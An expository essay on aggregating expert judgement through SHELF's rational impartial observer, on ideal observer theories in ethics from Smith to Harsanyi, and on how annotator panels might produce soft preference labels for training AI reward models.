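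### What happens in a SHELF workshop

O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley used the behavioural approach when they developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. SHELF lets experts hear each other's reasons and includes a procedure for stating what an outsider should conclude from them.

The organisers first choose four to eight experts. O'Hagan advises them to pick people who will listen to the other members without automatically deferring to any of them. The organisers also compile an evidence dossier and ask the experts to add anything missing. The dossier helps counter people's tendency to give too much weight to evidence that comes easily to mind, such as their own recent work. At the workshop, the experts practise making probability judgements, review the dossier and agree on an exact definition of the quantity.

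The experts then write down their judgements privately. They start with the lowest and highest plausible values, since thinking about extremes early helps prevent overconfidence. Next they give the median, the value the quantity is equally likely to be above or below, and then the two quartiles, which split the ranges below and above the median into equally likely parts.

The facilitator now reveals everyone's judgements and asks the experts to explain their differences, referring to the dossier where they can. Facilitators must draw out quiet members and stop people from repeating themselves. O'Hagan also reminds them that an argument is no stronger because two people make it. In the wrong-date example, six annotators preferred the clearer answer. A vote would count all six, but a SHELF facilitator would treat the answer's clarity as one argument and the wrong date as another.

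After the discussion, the facilitator asks the experts what a rational impartial observer, or RIO, might reasonably believe after seeing their private judgements and hearing them talk, rather than what they now believe themselves. The facilitator tells them that RIO wouldn't completely agree with any of them but would see merit in all their opinions. RIO would also give more weight to views with better arguments behind them, and the experts judge how much more.

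The experts don't have to adopt RIO's view as their own. O'Hagan expects them to still hold different beliefs afterwards, and thinks that pushing them into an artificial consensus would produce a distribution with no clear meaning. An expert who puts the chance of some outcome at 10% can still accept that a newcomer who had heard both sides might put it at 25%.

To get RIO's distribution, the facilitator picks three values of the quantity and asks the group what probability RIO would give to the true figure being above or below each one. The facilitator switches from medians to probabilities because experts asked for RIO's median would tend to bargain over their own medians. The facilitator also chooses the middle value so that the answer is unlikely to be 0.5, which O'Hagan considers too easy. Software then fits a smooth distribution to the three probabilities, and the experts check whether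 it still represents what RIO might think.

O'Hagan can therefore answer his own question by saying that the distribution is RIO's. RIO is fictional, but the idea has practical uses. For example, if a project needs estimates of two quantities, the facilitator can ask whether learning one would change RIO's beliefs about the other. With a formula, there is no observer to ask about, so the facilitator or the client has to decide whether to treat the quantities as independent.

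### The Horizon 2035 workshop

O'Hagan illustrates the procedure with a workshop he ran in July 2014 for Horizon 2035, a project that advised the British government on future demand for health services. He altered some details for the article. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, estimated how the rate of long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease would change by 2035 among people aged 85 and over. They spent the morning on training, a practice exercise and a review of the evidence.

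The experts' private judgements varied widely. After the discussion, the group decided that RIO would give a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4%. Only one of the five experts had privately given this a probability below 0.25, so a simple average would have been above 0.2 unless that expert had said zero and the other four had all said exactly 0.25.

RIO's view therefore differed from what equal weighting would almost certainly have produced. The difference could be a success, if the low expert had the best arguments, or it could be the result of groupthink, in which a group settles on a view that everyone finds acceptable and becomes too confident in it.

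To check for groupthink, a SHELF facilitator compares the group's uncertainty with the spread of the experts' private judgements. If the group is more certain than that spread would suggest, and the discussion doesn't explain why, the facilitator challenges the result on RIO's behalf. O'Hagan writes that somebody did question the 0.2 and that the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the workshop's written record mentions neither the challenge nor the reasons. He concedes that readers will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible. Unlike a formula's result, a RIO judgement can be checked only if someone writes down the reasons for it.

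### When a panel can't agree on RIO's view

O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts have "never failed" to agree on a distribution for RIO. But statisticians at the drug company GSK ran more than 30 SHELF sessions in 2015 and 2016, and *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes some that didn't reach agreement. In some cases experts couldn't put their own beliefs aside, and in others their differences were fundamental and valid.

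One panel had to estimate how many patients on a placebo would have a flare-up of a rare disease during a trial. To join the trial, patients needed at least two flare-ups in the previous year and four weeks of stable treatment just before the trial began. One physician suspected that doctors keen to enrol their patients would lower the patients' doses, wait for flare-ups, and then restore the old doses. The trial would then fill with stable patients who rarely have flare-ups. Another physician expected that training would get doctors to follow the rules as intended.

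The panel ended with two distributions, one that everyone except the second physician agreed on and one based on that physician's view. The company calculated the trial's chance of success under each and revised the entry criteria to reduce the risk. Averaging the two would have hidden the disagreement, which was the panel's most useful finding.

Another GSK panel split into three factions over how patients would respond to standard treatment. The discussion revealed that some experts were thinking of patients new to treatment, and others of patients for whom standard treatment had already failed. Once the facilitator explained which group the trial would enrol, the panel agreed. The panel needed a clearer question more than an impartial observer, and its split resembles the disagreements among annotators that come from missing context.

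O'Hagan's perfect record and GSK's mixed one are compatible. His record is that of one facilitator, who helped design the method and advises against inviting people with very firm opinions. He suggests they could send in their judgements in writing instead. Leaving them out of the discussion makes agreement easier, but it means that a stubborn expert who happens to be right is absent when the others decide what RIO would think.

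Agreement may also be a poor sign of accuracy. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) uses panels whose questions now have known answers and concludes that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs. He wasn't studying RIO, but the result is a reason not to judge SHELF by how often its panels agree.

### One panel, three methods

A better test is to ask a panel questions with known answers. In March 2019, Williams and colleagues asked ten such questions of three consultants helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The consultants answered privately, then answered the same questions as a group using SHELF. The researchers combined the private answers in two ways, with equal weights and with Cooke's method. For Cooke's method, they set the weights for each question using the other nine.

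They scored the results in three ways. The first score, shown in the first row below, is based on the squared distance between the median and the true answer. The logarithmic score is −ln f(r), where f(r) is the density that the distribution gives to the true answer r. The quadratic score also rewards density at the true answer, but subtracts a term that is larger for narrow distributions.

| | SHELF | Cooke's method | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
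|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (lower is better) | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

SHELF came first on the two scores that assess the whole distribution, and Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. Both beat every individual expert on all three scores. Equal weighting did slightly worse than Expert 3 on squared error, although nobody could have known in advance that Expert 3 would be the best.

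With three experts and ten questions, these differences are very uncertain. If the logarithmic scores are totals over the ten questions, SHELF's lead of 1.4 over Cooke's method means its density at the true answer was typically about 15% higher than Cooke's, and one or two questions could account for the lead. Squared error also depends on the units of each question, so one question about large numbers can dominate it.

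The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may have favoured SHELF. The experts made their private judgements online without a facilitator, and some were unclear about what certain quantities meant until the group meeting. Both formulas used those private judgements, while the SHELF answers came after the quantities had been explained.

SHELF's distributions were generally narrower than those from the other two methods. Williams and colleagues say that this could reflect either overconfidence or a real gain in knowledge. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a narrow distribution that misses the true value, so SHELF's good result suggests that the narrowness did little harm on these ten questions. But on two of them, the experts and all three methods overestimated the answer, and discussion among the same three people does not seem to have corrected the error.

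Discussion had a clearer effect on the estimates of the trial's own quantities. For two of them, the experts with lower estimates raised them after a colleague described the variety of types of motor neurone disease. For two others, the group used published data to justify giving high values less weight, and the final distributions put more weight on low values than the individual ones had. Linear pooling can't produce a shift beyond the experts' original range, because the mean of a weighted average of their distributions always lies between the lowest and highest of their own means.

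### The case for a formula

Supporters of mathematical aggregation have good reasons to distrust a group's account of what RIO would believe. A senior or forceful member can sway the result, and the experts judge arguments they made themselves. An expert who lost the argument might still describe RIO as halfway persuaded.

Cooke's alternative is "rational consensus", in which everyone commits to a method of combining the judgements before seeing the result. The experts don't need to agree about the quantity. Hanea and Nane explain that the method should be open to scrutiny, tested against real answers, neutral and fair.

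A formula is also easier to test than a discussion. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, note that analysts can leave out a seed question, recalculate the weights, and see how well the pool predicts the missing answer. Analysts can't rerun a discussion in the same way. A panel can still answer seed questions through SHELF, as the three consultants did, but this takes more of the experts' time.

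Consensus can also conceal uncertainty that a decision-maker needs to know about. A task force of the health economics society ISPOR warns that consensus methods may produce artificially narrow distributions (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*). It considers these methods less suitable for deciding whether to pay for more research, since that decision depends on how much experts still disagree. The task force thinks RIO reduces the problem if the facilitator is experienced. It also says SHELF may suit questions with very little evidence, where experts have more to learn from one another.

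The IDEA protocol is a middle course in which experts judge privately, discuss their reasons, and judge privately again, and a formula then combines the second set of judgements. The experts still exchange arguments, but they don't bargain over a joint answer. Hanea and colleagues report that experts in IDEA studies tend to stay close to their first judgements unless they hear a good reason to move, and that discussion usually improves the group's result.

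IDEA raises the possibility that discussion accounts for most of SHELF's effect and RIO adds little. The motor neurone study can't settle this, because SHELF had both a discussion and an imagined observer, while the two formulas had neither. An experiment could separate the two effects by collecting new private judgements after a single discussion and comparing their average with the distribution that the same people attribute to RIO.

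In 2021, Hanea and colleagues knew of no experiment large enough to compare the main protocols reliably, and they called the motor neurone study very preliminary. In 2024, the ISPOR task force compared five protocols on their design and suitability for different settings, but not on their accuracy. The evidence so far gives some support for letting experts exchange reasons and for weighting them by past performance. It doesn't show that imagining an impartial observer makes a panel more accurate.

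The results for performance weights also may not carry over to preference labels. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues note in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that these results come from estimates of continuous quantities, such as a disease rate. The chance that answer A is better than answer B is closer to the probability of a single event, and measuring an expert's skill at giving probabilities for single events takes many more seed questions.

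### Quantities with a true value

SHELF's developers describe it as a way to obtain probability distributions for "uncertain quantities". Each of these quantities has one true value that the experts don't know. For example, once the rate of long-term conditions in 2035 is known, people can compare it with what the panel thought RIO would believe. Hanea and colleagues similarly limit expert elicitation in general to questions whose answers somebody could in principle verify, and exclude value judgements and stakeholders' preferences.

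The wrong-date example falls partly within this boundary, because the event has a real date and a panel could state RIO's probability that answer A gets it wrong. But the observer's 0.9 in favour of B also includes a judgement about how to weigh clarity against accuracy, so no later discovery could show that 0.9 was a better figure than 0.8.

When the annotators disagree only about length and tone, the wording of the question matters even more. A panel could estimate an answer for RIO in the usual way if the question is "What share of users would prefer the longer answer?", because that share has a true value, but "Which answer is better?" may not have a true answer.

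Descriptions of RIO's task differ. O'Hagan's experts say what RIO might believe about the quantity. In the account by Soares and colleagues, when consensus doesn't come naturally, the experts consider how RIO would characterise the group's views. These can be very different tasks. In the wrong-date case, an observer who characterises the group's views reports that most annotators liked A, whereas an observer who forms a belief looks up the date. With length and tone, RIO may only be able to describe the group's views fairly, unless there is some further standard for what makes one answer better. Ideal observer theories in ethics try to supply such a standard.

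## What does ideal observer ethics say the observer would conclude?

In a typical ideal observer theory, an action is right if and only if an informed and impartial observer would approve of it. Most of these theories describe the observer in detail but specify few of its verdicts. The economist John Harsanyi's version is an exception because it implies that the observer prefers whatever gives people the highest average utility.

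### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) starts from how people judge one another. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation and approve of what they did if we can share the feelings behind it. We also notice that other people judge us in the same way. Smith compares society to a mirror because he thinks someone who grew up alone could no more consider whether their conduct was good than whether their face was beautiful.

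But real spectators may praise us for something we didn't do, or have a personal reason to take our side. Smith thinks such praise gives little satisfaction, because people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. So they learn to imagine a spectator who knows what happened and has no connection with anyone involved, and to ask what that person would feel. Smith calls this imagined person the impartial spectator and identifies it with conscience.

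The spectator mainly corrects for self-interest. Smith writes that a vast landscape seen through his window looks smaller than the room he is sitting in, and that he can compare their sizes only by imagining himself at a similar distance from both. Our own interests look too large in the same way. Smith imagines a kind-hearted European who hears that an earthquake has destroyed China. The man expresses his sorrow and sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the thought of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger would horrify him. Smith explains that the impartial spectator reminds the man that he is only one person among many.

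This spectator is fallible. Smith compares public opinion to a lower court and conscience to a court of appeal. But when everyone loudly condemns us, the imagined spectator takes our side only "with fear and hesitation". Smith's last resort for people in this position is the judgement of God.

In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe develops Smith's account in two stages. A "societal" spectator applies one society's standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. A "universal" spectator counts the interests of everyone an action affects, and can therefore judge the standards themselves. For example, a societal spectator among slaveholders might settle a dispute between two of them impartially without considering the slaves. A slaveholder who learned more about the slaves' lives, and imagined what it was like to be them, might begin to count their interests too. Ben-Moshe's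 historical case is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton used his experience to correct false claims about Africans and described the terror of people whom slavers had taken from their homes.

### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known modern version of ideal observer theory comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951) that a moral statement about something means that any ideal observer would react to that thing in a certain way.

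Firth's observer knows every fact except the moral ones, because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which actions were right. The observer is also "omnipercipient", or able to imagine vividly what everyone involved experiences. This is a separate requirement because a person can know that an operation is painful without having much sense of the pain. The observer is disinterested, with no personal stake in the case, and dispassionate, with no special feelings such as jealousy or loyalty towards particular people. Finally, the observer reacts consistently to similar cases and is otherwise a normal human being.

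Firth's ideal observer is much more godlike than Smith's spectator. Ben-Moshe quotes Firth's remark that any plausible account of an ideal observer will be "a partial description of God". Smith distinguished conscience from the all-seeing judge, while Firth gives the observer much of that judge's knowledge.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt's list of the theory's merits. On this theory, moral opinions can be correct or incorrect, but feelings still have a central place in ethics. The theory also explains why we seek advice from knowledgeable and impartial people, and why we abandon our own opinions when we trace them to self-interest or ignorance.

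### Does approval make an action right?

Philosophers use the observer to make two different claims. The constitutive claim is that the observer's approval makes an action right, which is how Kawall defines ideal observer theory. The evidential claim is that an action is right or wrong regardless of what the observer thinks, but the observer is an excellent judge of which it is. The observer's verdict is then evidence of rightness in the same way that a good watch is evidence of the time.

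The rational impartial observer (RIO) in a SHELF workshop fits only the evidential claim, because the quantity being estimated has a true value whatever RIO believes. There may be no such value for matters like length and tone. A constitutive theory would still make one answer better, because the better answer would be whichever one an ideal observer preferred. But that helps only if ideal observers would prefer one of the answers, and Firth's list of traits, which is less specific than Harsanyi's theory, gives no obvious reason why they would.

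### An equal chance of being anyone

In papers from 1953 and 1955, Harsanyi interpreted impartiality as ignorance of who one will be. Someone judges a situation impartially by imagining that they must live in it, with an equal chance of being each person there and having that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The better situation is the one a rational person would choose under these conditions.

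Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the argument with two people sharing fruit. In a variation on their example, Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Gambles fix the values in between. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.8 if she is indifferent between a certain apple and a gamble with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. Now suppose that there is one apple and one strawberry to share:

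| | Utility of the apple | Utility of the strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Both of them want the apple. If Ann gets it, the observer has a 50% chance of being Ann with an apple and a 50% chance of being Bob with a strawberry. The observer can replace each fruit with the gamble that its owner considers equally good. The overall chance of ending up with a banana is then:

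0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

If Bob gets the apple, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. When the only possible outcomes are a banana and a coconut, a rational observer who prefers bananas wants the higher chance of a banana, so Bob should get the apple. Each of these figures is also the average of the two people's utilities. For n people, the value of a situation x is:

W(x) = (1/n) × (u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x))

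Here uⱼ(x) is person j's utility in x. In the earlier example where the majority slightly preferred answer A and the minority strongly preferred B, this observer chooses B.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, identifies four assumptions that Harsanyi's result needs. The observer must rank gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The observer must assume an equal chance of being each person. When imagining life as Bob, the observer must want what Bob wants. All observers must also agree on how being one person in one situation compares with being someone else in another. Mongin shows that the first three assumptions are not enough, although Harsanyi's own presentation suggests that they are.

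Having no idea who you will be is different from knowing that you have an equal chance of being anyone. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, in which people choose without knowing their place in society. He rejected probabilities altogether and concluded that people should protect the worst-off. Mongin keeps probabilities but lets each observer assign their own. The result is still an average, but some people may count for more than others.

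### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The fruit example relied on the unstated assumption that the difference between a coconut and a banana matters equally to Ann and Bob. Suppose an observer thinks this difference matters twice as much to Ann, and so doubles her utilities. Giving her the apple now scores (1.6 + 0.5)/2 = 1.05, and giving it to Bob scores (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Ann should get the apple, although neither person's preferences have changed.

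Ann's and Bob's choices can't show which scale is right, because each of them only chooses between fruits for themselves. Harsanyi believed that psychology could, because he thought observers who knew all the causes of people's preferences would agree about how much satisfaction each person would get from each situation.

Mongin replies that this wouldn't be enough, because two observers can agree about how satisfying two lives are and still prefer different ones. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, cheerful shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried. Both may understand the two lives perfectly. Without the assumption that all observers make the same comparisons, each observer i has a separate formula:

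Wᵢ(x) = (1/n) × (uᵢ₁(x) + uᵢ₂(x) + … + uᵢₙ(x))

Here uᵢⱼ is person j's utility on the scale that observer i uses for that person. An observer who treats Ann and Bob alike gives Bob the apple, and one who doubles Ann's scale gives it to her. Both are impartial in Harsanyi's sense. In Mongin's view, Harsanyi's argument therefore leads to many impartial observers instead of one.

A preference dataset can't settle the choice of scale either, since votes don't record how much each answer mattered to each person.

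### Risk and inequality

Another objection, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that these utilities reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how well off people are, because the utilities are inferred from choices between gambles.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with two outcomes. In the first, two people each have five units of well-being. In the second, one person has ten and the other has none, so the total is the same. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. The average utility is then 2.24 in the equal outcome and 1.58 in the unequal one, so the observer prefers equality. The observer would prefer the unequal outcome only if the luckier person had more than 20 units.

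An observer like this gives extra weight to people who are badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. An observer whose utility rises in a straight line with well-being would be indifferent between the two outcomes, as classical utilitarians are. Harsanyi's formula is compatible with both views, so it doesn't determine how much inequality to accept. But it does imply that an observer who avoids risks with well-being must also object to inequality in well-being.

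In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether well-being has an exact scale of its own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to the size of boxes. We can tell that one box is bigger than another by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. If well-being is similarly indefinite, we may be free to adopt the scale derived from preferences between gambles. That would make Harsanyi's observer a utilitarian, but partly because we chose a definition that produces this result.

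### Trading one person's loss for another's gain

Rawls also objected that utilitarians treat society as if it were a single person. Someone who has a painful operation today for better health next year gets both the pain and the benefit. If one person has the pain and another gets the benefit, nobody has compensated the first. Harsanyi's observer treats the two cases alike because the observer imagines having an equal chance of living either person's life.

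Smith's spectator seems to judge theft differently from Harsanyi's observer, who ranks outcomes by average utility. Smith writes that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the poor man would gain much more than the rich man would lose. If the victim loses one unit of utility and the thief gains ten, average utility rises. Harsanyi could reply that theft makes everyone less secure and so lowers the average in the long run. Smith mentions this danger too, but his spectator condemns the thief for unfairly putting himself first, however much he gains.

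The contrast is only partial, because Smith also praises people who give up their own great interests for the still greater interests of others. He rules out hurting someone else for one's own benefit. Ben-Moshe concludes that the spectator compares people's interests while respecting each person's own perspective, without fusing everyone's desires into one system. This view avoids Rawls's objection but lacks the precision of Harsanyi's formula. Smith gives no general method for choosing between a large benefit to one stranger and small benefits to many.

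### Knowing what an omniscient observer would feel

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in a passage that Kawall quotes, objects that although most people can try to be impartial, nobody can imagine knowing everything. She thinks we can guess an ideal observer's reaction only as far as we can imagine the observer's standpoint.

Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, presents a related difficulty as one of David Hume's reasons for choosing a different standard. People who disagree about an action's distant effects will also disagree about how an ideal observer would see those effects, so appealing to the observer only repeats the dispute. On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume preferred a "general point of view" that ordinary people can adopt by considering how a person's character tends to affect those around them, and ignoring accidents of fortune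 and remote consequences.

Kawall answers that we need only predict the observer's reactions, just as we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. This is often easy. For example, we don't have to be omniscient to expect that an ideal observer would object to torture. In harder cases, we can gather facts and talk to people who may notice biases that we can't see in ourselves. We can also learn from people with exceptional moral character. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who founded a house for the homeless in New York during the Great Depression.

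Kawall also points out that a standard of rightness need not be a method for making decisions. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child does the right thing without thinking about ideal observers. When people lack a crucial fact they couldn't have discovered, their action may be justified even though it isn't right. An ideal observer would know not to blame them. Kawall adds that Hume's standard has a similar problem, because two people who disagree may each believe they have adopted the general point of view.

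These replies show that people can often know what an ideal observer would approve of, but the replies work best when the answer is already fairly clear. Nobody can check a prediction about an ideal observer the way we can check one about bats, by watching them. Cooke's method for weighting experts relies on questions with known answers, and ideal observer ethics has no agreed equivalent. Even choosing Dorothy Day as a guide requires some prior agreement about what makes a person good. Sayre-McCord concedes that everyone's best estimates of the observer's reaction might be close enough to settle disputes, but he thinks people's different views of an action's effects will almost certainly reappear in those estimates.

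The objection is weaker when someone can find the missing fact, as in the wrong-date example, than when people agree on the facts and still disagree.

### When ideal observers disagree

Firth's definition refers to any ideal observer, so he assumes that they would all react the same way. Brandt doubted this. He had done fieldwork among the Hopi people of Arizona, whose children played roughly with captured birds that often died, and the adults didn't seem to object. Brandt looked for a difference in factual beliefs that would explain why he reacted differently, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but didn't find one. If people can agree on the facts and still react differently, complete information may not make them agree. Requiring the observer to be otherwise normal doesn't solve this, because normal people also differ in how they react.

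Suppose half of all possible ideal observers would approve of an action and half would disapprove. On Firth's definition, the action is then neither right nor wrong, because the observers would neither all approve nor all disapprove. If their verdicts are only evidence of what is right, half of the observers may be mistaken, but we would have no way to tell which half.

Disagreement between ordinary people is less of a problem. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can explain it. If one person calls an action right and another calls it wrong, they are making claims about the same observers that can't both be true.

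The philosopher Thomas Carson accepts that ideal observers might disagree. In a passage Ben-Moshe quotes, he concludes that if they would agree about some moral questions and not others, only the questions on which they agree have objectively correct answers.

Ben-Moshe defends a similar view using Smith's spectator. The universal spectator rules out practices such as slavery and genocide everywhere, but leaves room for local customs. Smith observed that manners Russians would admire as polite would seem barbaric at the French court, and he thought each nation's manners generally suited its situation. But he condemned the killing of infants in ancient Greece, even though long custom had made it seem acceptable there.

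This intermediate view is more plausible than complete agreement or complete relativism, but someone still has to separate harmless customs from shared prejudices. Ben-Moshe does this by asking whether a practice takes into account the interests and perspectives of all the people it affects. This test gives a clear answer about slavery, but it doesn't apply to Brandt's birds because it covers only people.

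### Why these traits and not others?

A philosopher could try to remove the remaining disagreement by giving the observer more traits. Kawall considers an observer who is virtuous as well as omniscient, and therefore compassionate and honest. But he acknowledges that this version needs a separate account of the virtues. Someone who favours harsh punishments could ask for a sterner observer, and might get different verdicts.

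The philosopher David Enoch argues that the choice of traits is especially hard to justify on the constitutive view, which holds that the observers' reactions make things right. If observers merely detected what is right, we would want them to be informed and impartial because those traits would make them more accurate, just as a watch needs to be in working order to tell the time. On the constitutive view there is nothing for them to detect, so it is unclear why an informed person's reaction should count for more than an ignorant person's.

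Ben-Moshe justifies the observer's knowledge and impartiality by the way people already correct one another. Suppose a mother praises her son for a drawing that his brother made. He may enjoy the praise at first, but it will probably stop satisfying him because she is wrong about who made the drawing. Later he may discount even her praise for his own work, since she is his mother, and look for a judge who has no personal stake in praising him. Knowledge and impartiality therefore remedy faults that people find in real judges. This process doesn't require a judge who knows everything, so Ben-Moshe's "modest" observer knows enough to judge the case and remains recognisably human.

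This explains only why we should prefer an informed, impartial judge. To reach the constitutive claim, Ben-Moshe adds that moral judgement begins with people's approval and disapproval, so it is reasonable to think that their approval under better conditions determines what is right.

That last step is the weakest. A moral realist, who believes that some things are right regardless of how anyone feels, can accept the whole account of the drawing and still hold that the better judge sees its merits more accurately. Ben-Moshe acknowledges that the argument doesn't refute realism and is aimed mainly at people who already doubt it.

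Ben-Moshe also assumes that morality involves impartiality. Even a slaveholder accepts impartiality in disputes with other slaveholders, and with more information and sympathy he could come to apply it to everyone. Ben-Moshe adds that most people want to deserve approval, which gives them a reason to accept the universal spectator's authority. Newton's example shows that such a change is possible, but it doesn't show that a slaveholder who never changes is mistaken by his own standards, because he could insist that only other slaveholders' approval matters.

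A further problem is how to judge the spectator. If he evaluates his own reactions, he will automatically approve of them. If a second spectator evaluates them, we need to explain why the second one isn't the moral standard instead. Ben-Moshe proposes that we judge the spectator ourselves, by asking whether we could recognise him as the best version of ourselves. Smith's spectator could pass this test, but Firth's observer is too remote from human life to do so. Kawall's dissertation, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), also starts from real people. In his account, healthy humans identify the traits of a somewhat better judge, and judges of that kind identify the traits of an ideal one.

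### Where RIO fits

RIO resembles Smith's spectator more than Firth's observer, because RIO isn't omniscient and people construct its view from real judgements. Unlike the spectator, RIO doesn't need to weigh anyone's interests.

| Observer | What the observer knows | Whose interests the observer weighs | Must there be one verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's impartial spectator, as Ben-Moshe develops it | The facts that matter to the case | Those of all the people an action affects | Only on some questions, such as slavery; customs may differ |
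| Hume's general point of view, as Sayre-McCord reads it | How a type of character tends to affect people | Those of the person judged and the people around them | Yes, because its purpose is to give people a common standard |
| Firth's ideal observer | Every non-moral fact, and what everyone experiences | Everyone's, with no special concern for anyone | Yes, by definition, though Brandt doubts that all ideal observers would agree |
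| Harsanyi's impartial observer | Everyone's circumstances and preferences, but not which person the observer will be | Everyone's, equally | Each observer has one ranking, but observers who compare lives differently can have different rankings |
| RIO | The evidence, the experts' private judgements and their discussion | Nobody's; RIO weighs arguments about a quantity | The panel seeks one probability distribution, but some panels fail to agree on it |

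## How could annotators produce an impartial observer's label?

In the last step of a SHELF workshop, experts say what a rational impartial observer (RIO) would believe. A developer could apply this step to pairs of AI answers. Nobody seems to have published a preference model trained on such labels, so for now any procedure has to be adapted from expert elicitation, with support from experiments in which annotators discuss their labels.

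The closest studies each lack part of this approach. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, discussed disputed labels as a group, but used the results to test toxicity classifiers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses a panel's consensus as a training reward, but the panel consists of language models solving maths problems. Rewarding a model for matching the panel's consensus raised its score on a maths benchmark by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points for rewarding correct answers and 1.5 points for rewarding the model's own most frequent answer.

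Makers of preference datasets sometimes delete the cases that a panel would discuss. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators couldn't agree, even though every sample came with a written criterion.

### From private choices to one probability

The developer first decides on the exact question and gathers what the panel may need, such as the user's earlier messages and sources for factual claims. Three to five annotators then compare the two answers independently. Each picks an answer, gives a probability that it is the better one, and writes a sentence or two of reasons. Because they do this before seeing anyone else's view, the developer can still calculate the majority label and the vote share later.

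Next, the annotators read one another's reasons, without names or job titles. In Schaekermann et al. (2019), three sleep technologists first met in person to settle disagreements about recordings of sleeping patients. The most dominant or seemingly most expert member sometimes swayed the group, so the researchers switched to written comments under pseudonyms. A developer could also merge identical reasons, so that "A is clearer" appears once even if three people wrote it.

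Then the annotators reply to one another and look up whatever they can check. Bell and colleagues saved time at this stage by having the group discuss only disputed labels. Three annotators per language labelled 1,954 audio clips in English and Spanish. Each then reviewed the majority labels on their own and flagged any they disagreed with. A single flag was enough to send a clip to the group, where whoever had raised it explained why. The group also discussed clips that all three annotators had labelled differently.

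Bell and colleagues also used separate labels for two kinds of failure. "Cannot say" meant that the annotators agreed a clip didn't contain enough information, and "No consensus" meant that they still disagreed. A panel judging AI answers needs the same distinction, since a score of 0.5 alone could mean either.

Finally, each annotator answers a question such as "Someone with no stake in this has read the prompt, both answers and everything the panel has written. What probability would that person give to A being the better answer?" In SHELF, the group agrees on the figure. Annotators working online could instead answer privately, and the developer could average their answers. Averaging defeats part of SHELF's purpose, because the average of five guesses about RIO is again a figure that nobody believes. This hardly matters when the guesses are close together, but if they range from 0.2 to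 0.9, the panel has no shared idea of what RIO would think, and the developer would do better to keep the vote share.

A new vote is a poor substitute for these probabilities. Suppose three annotators put A's chance at 0.45 and two put it at 0.9. They would vote 3–2 for B, but their mean probability for A is 0.63. If discussion only moves everyone to that mean, the next vote will be 5–0 for A, even though the panel has learned nothing.

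### Training on a label of 0.8

Suppose a user pastes an error message and asks what caused it. Answer A blames an empty list and answer B blames an outdated library. Three of five annotators choose A and two choose B. In the discussion, one who chose A shows that the message usually comes from an empty list, and one who chose B shows that old versions of the library also produce it. Nobody can tell which version the user has, and the panel decides that RIO would put 0.8 on A.

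With d for the score gap between A and B, the soft-label loss is:

loss = −[0.8 ln σ(d) + 0.2 ln(1 − σ(d))]

The loss is smallest where σ(d) = 0.8, at a gap of d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386. The loss there is 0.500 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). It is higher on either side, at 0.693 for a gap of 0 and 0.649 for a gap of 3. It can't reach zero, because the label gives B a one-in-five chance. The private votes would have produced a label of 0.6 and a gap of 0.405.

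The 0.8 is the observer's confidence that A is better, but in the Bradley–Terry model it represents the share of people who would choose A. The two happen to match in this example. If 80% of the users who see this message have an empty list, and everyone prefers the diagnosis that fixes their program, then 80% would choose A.

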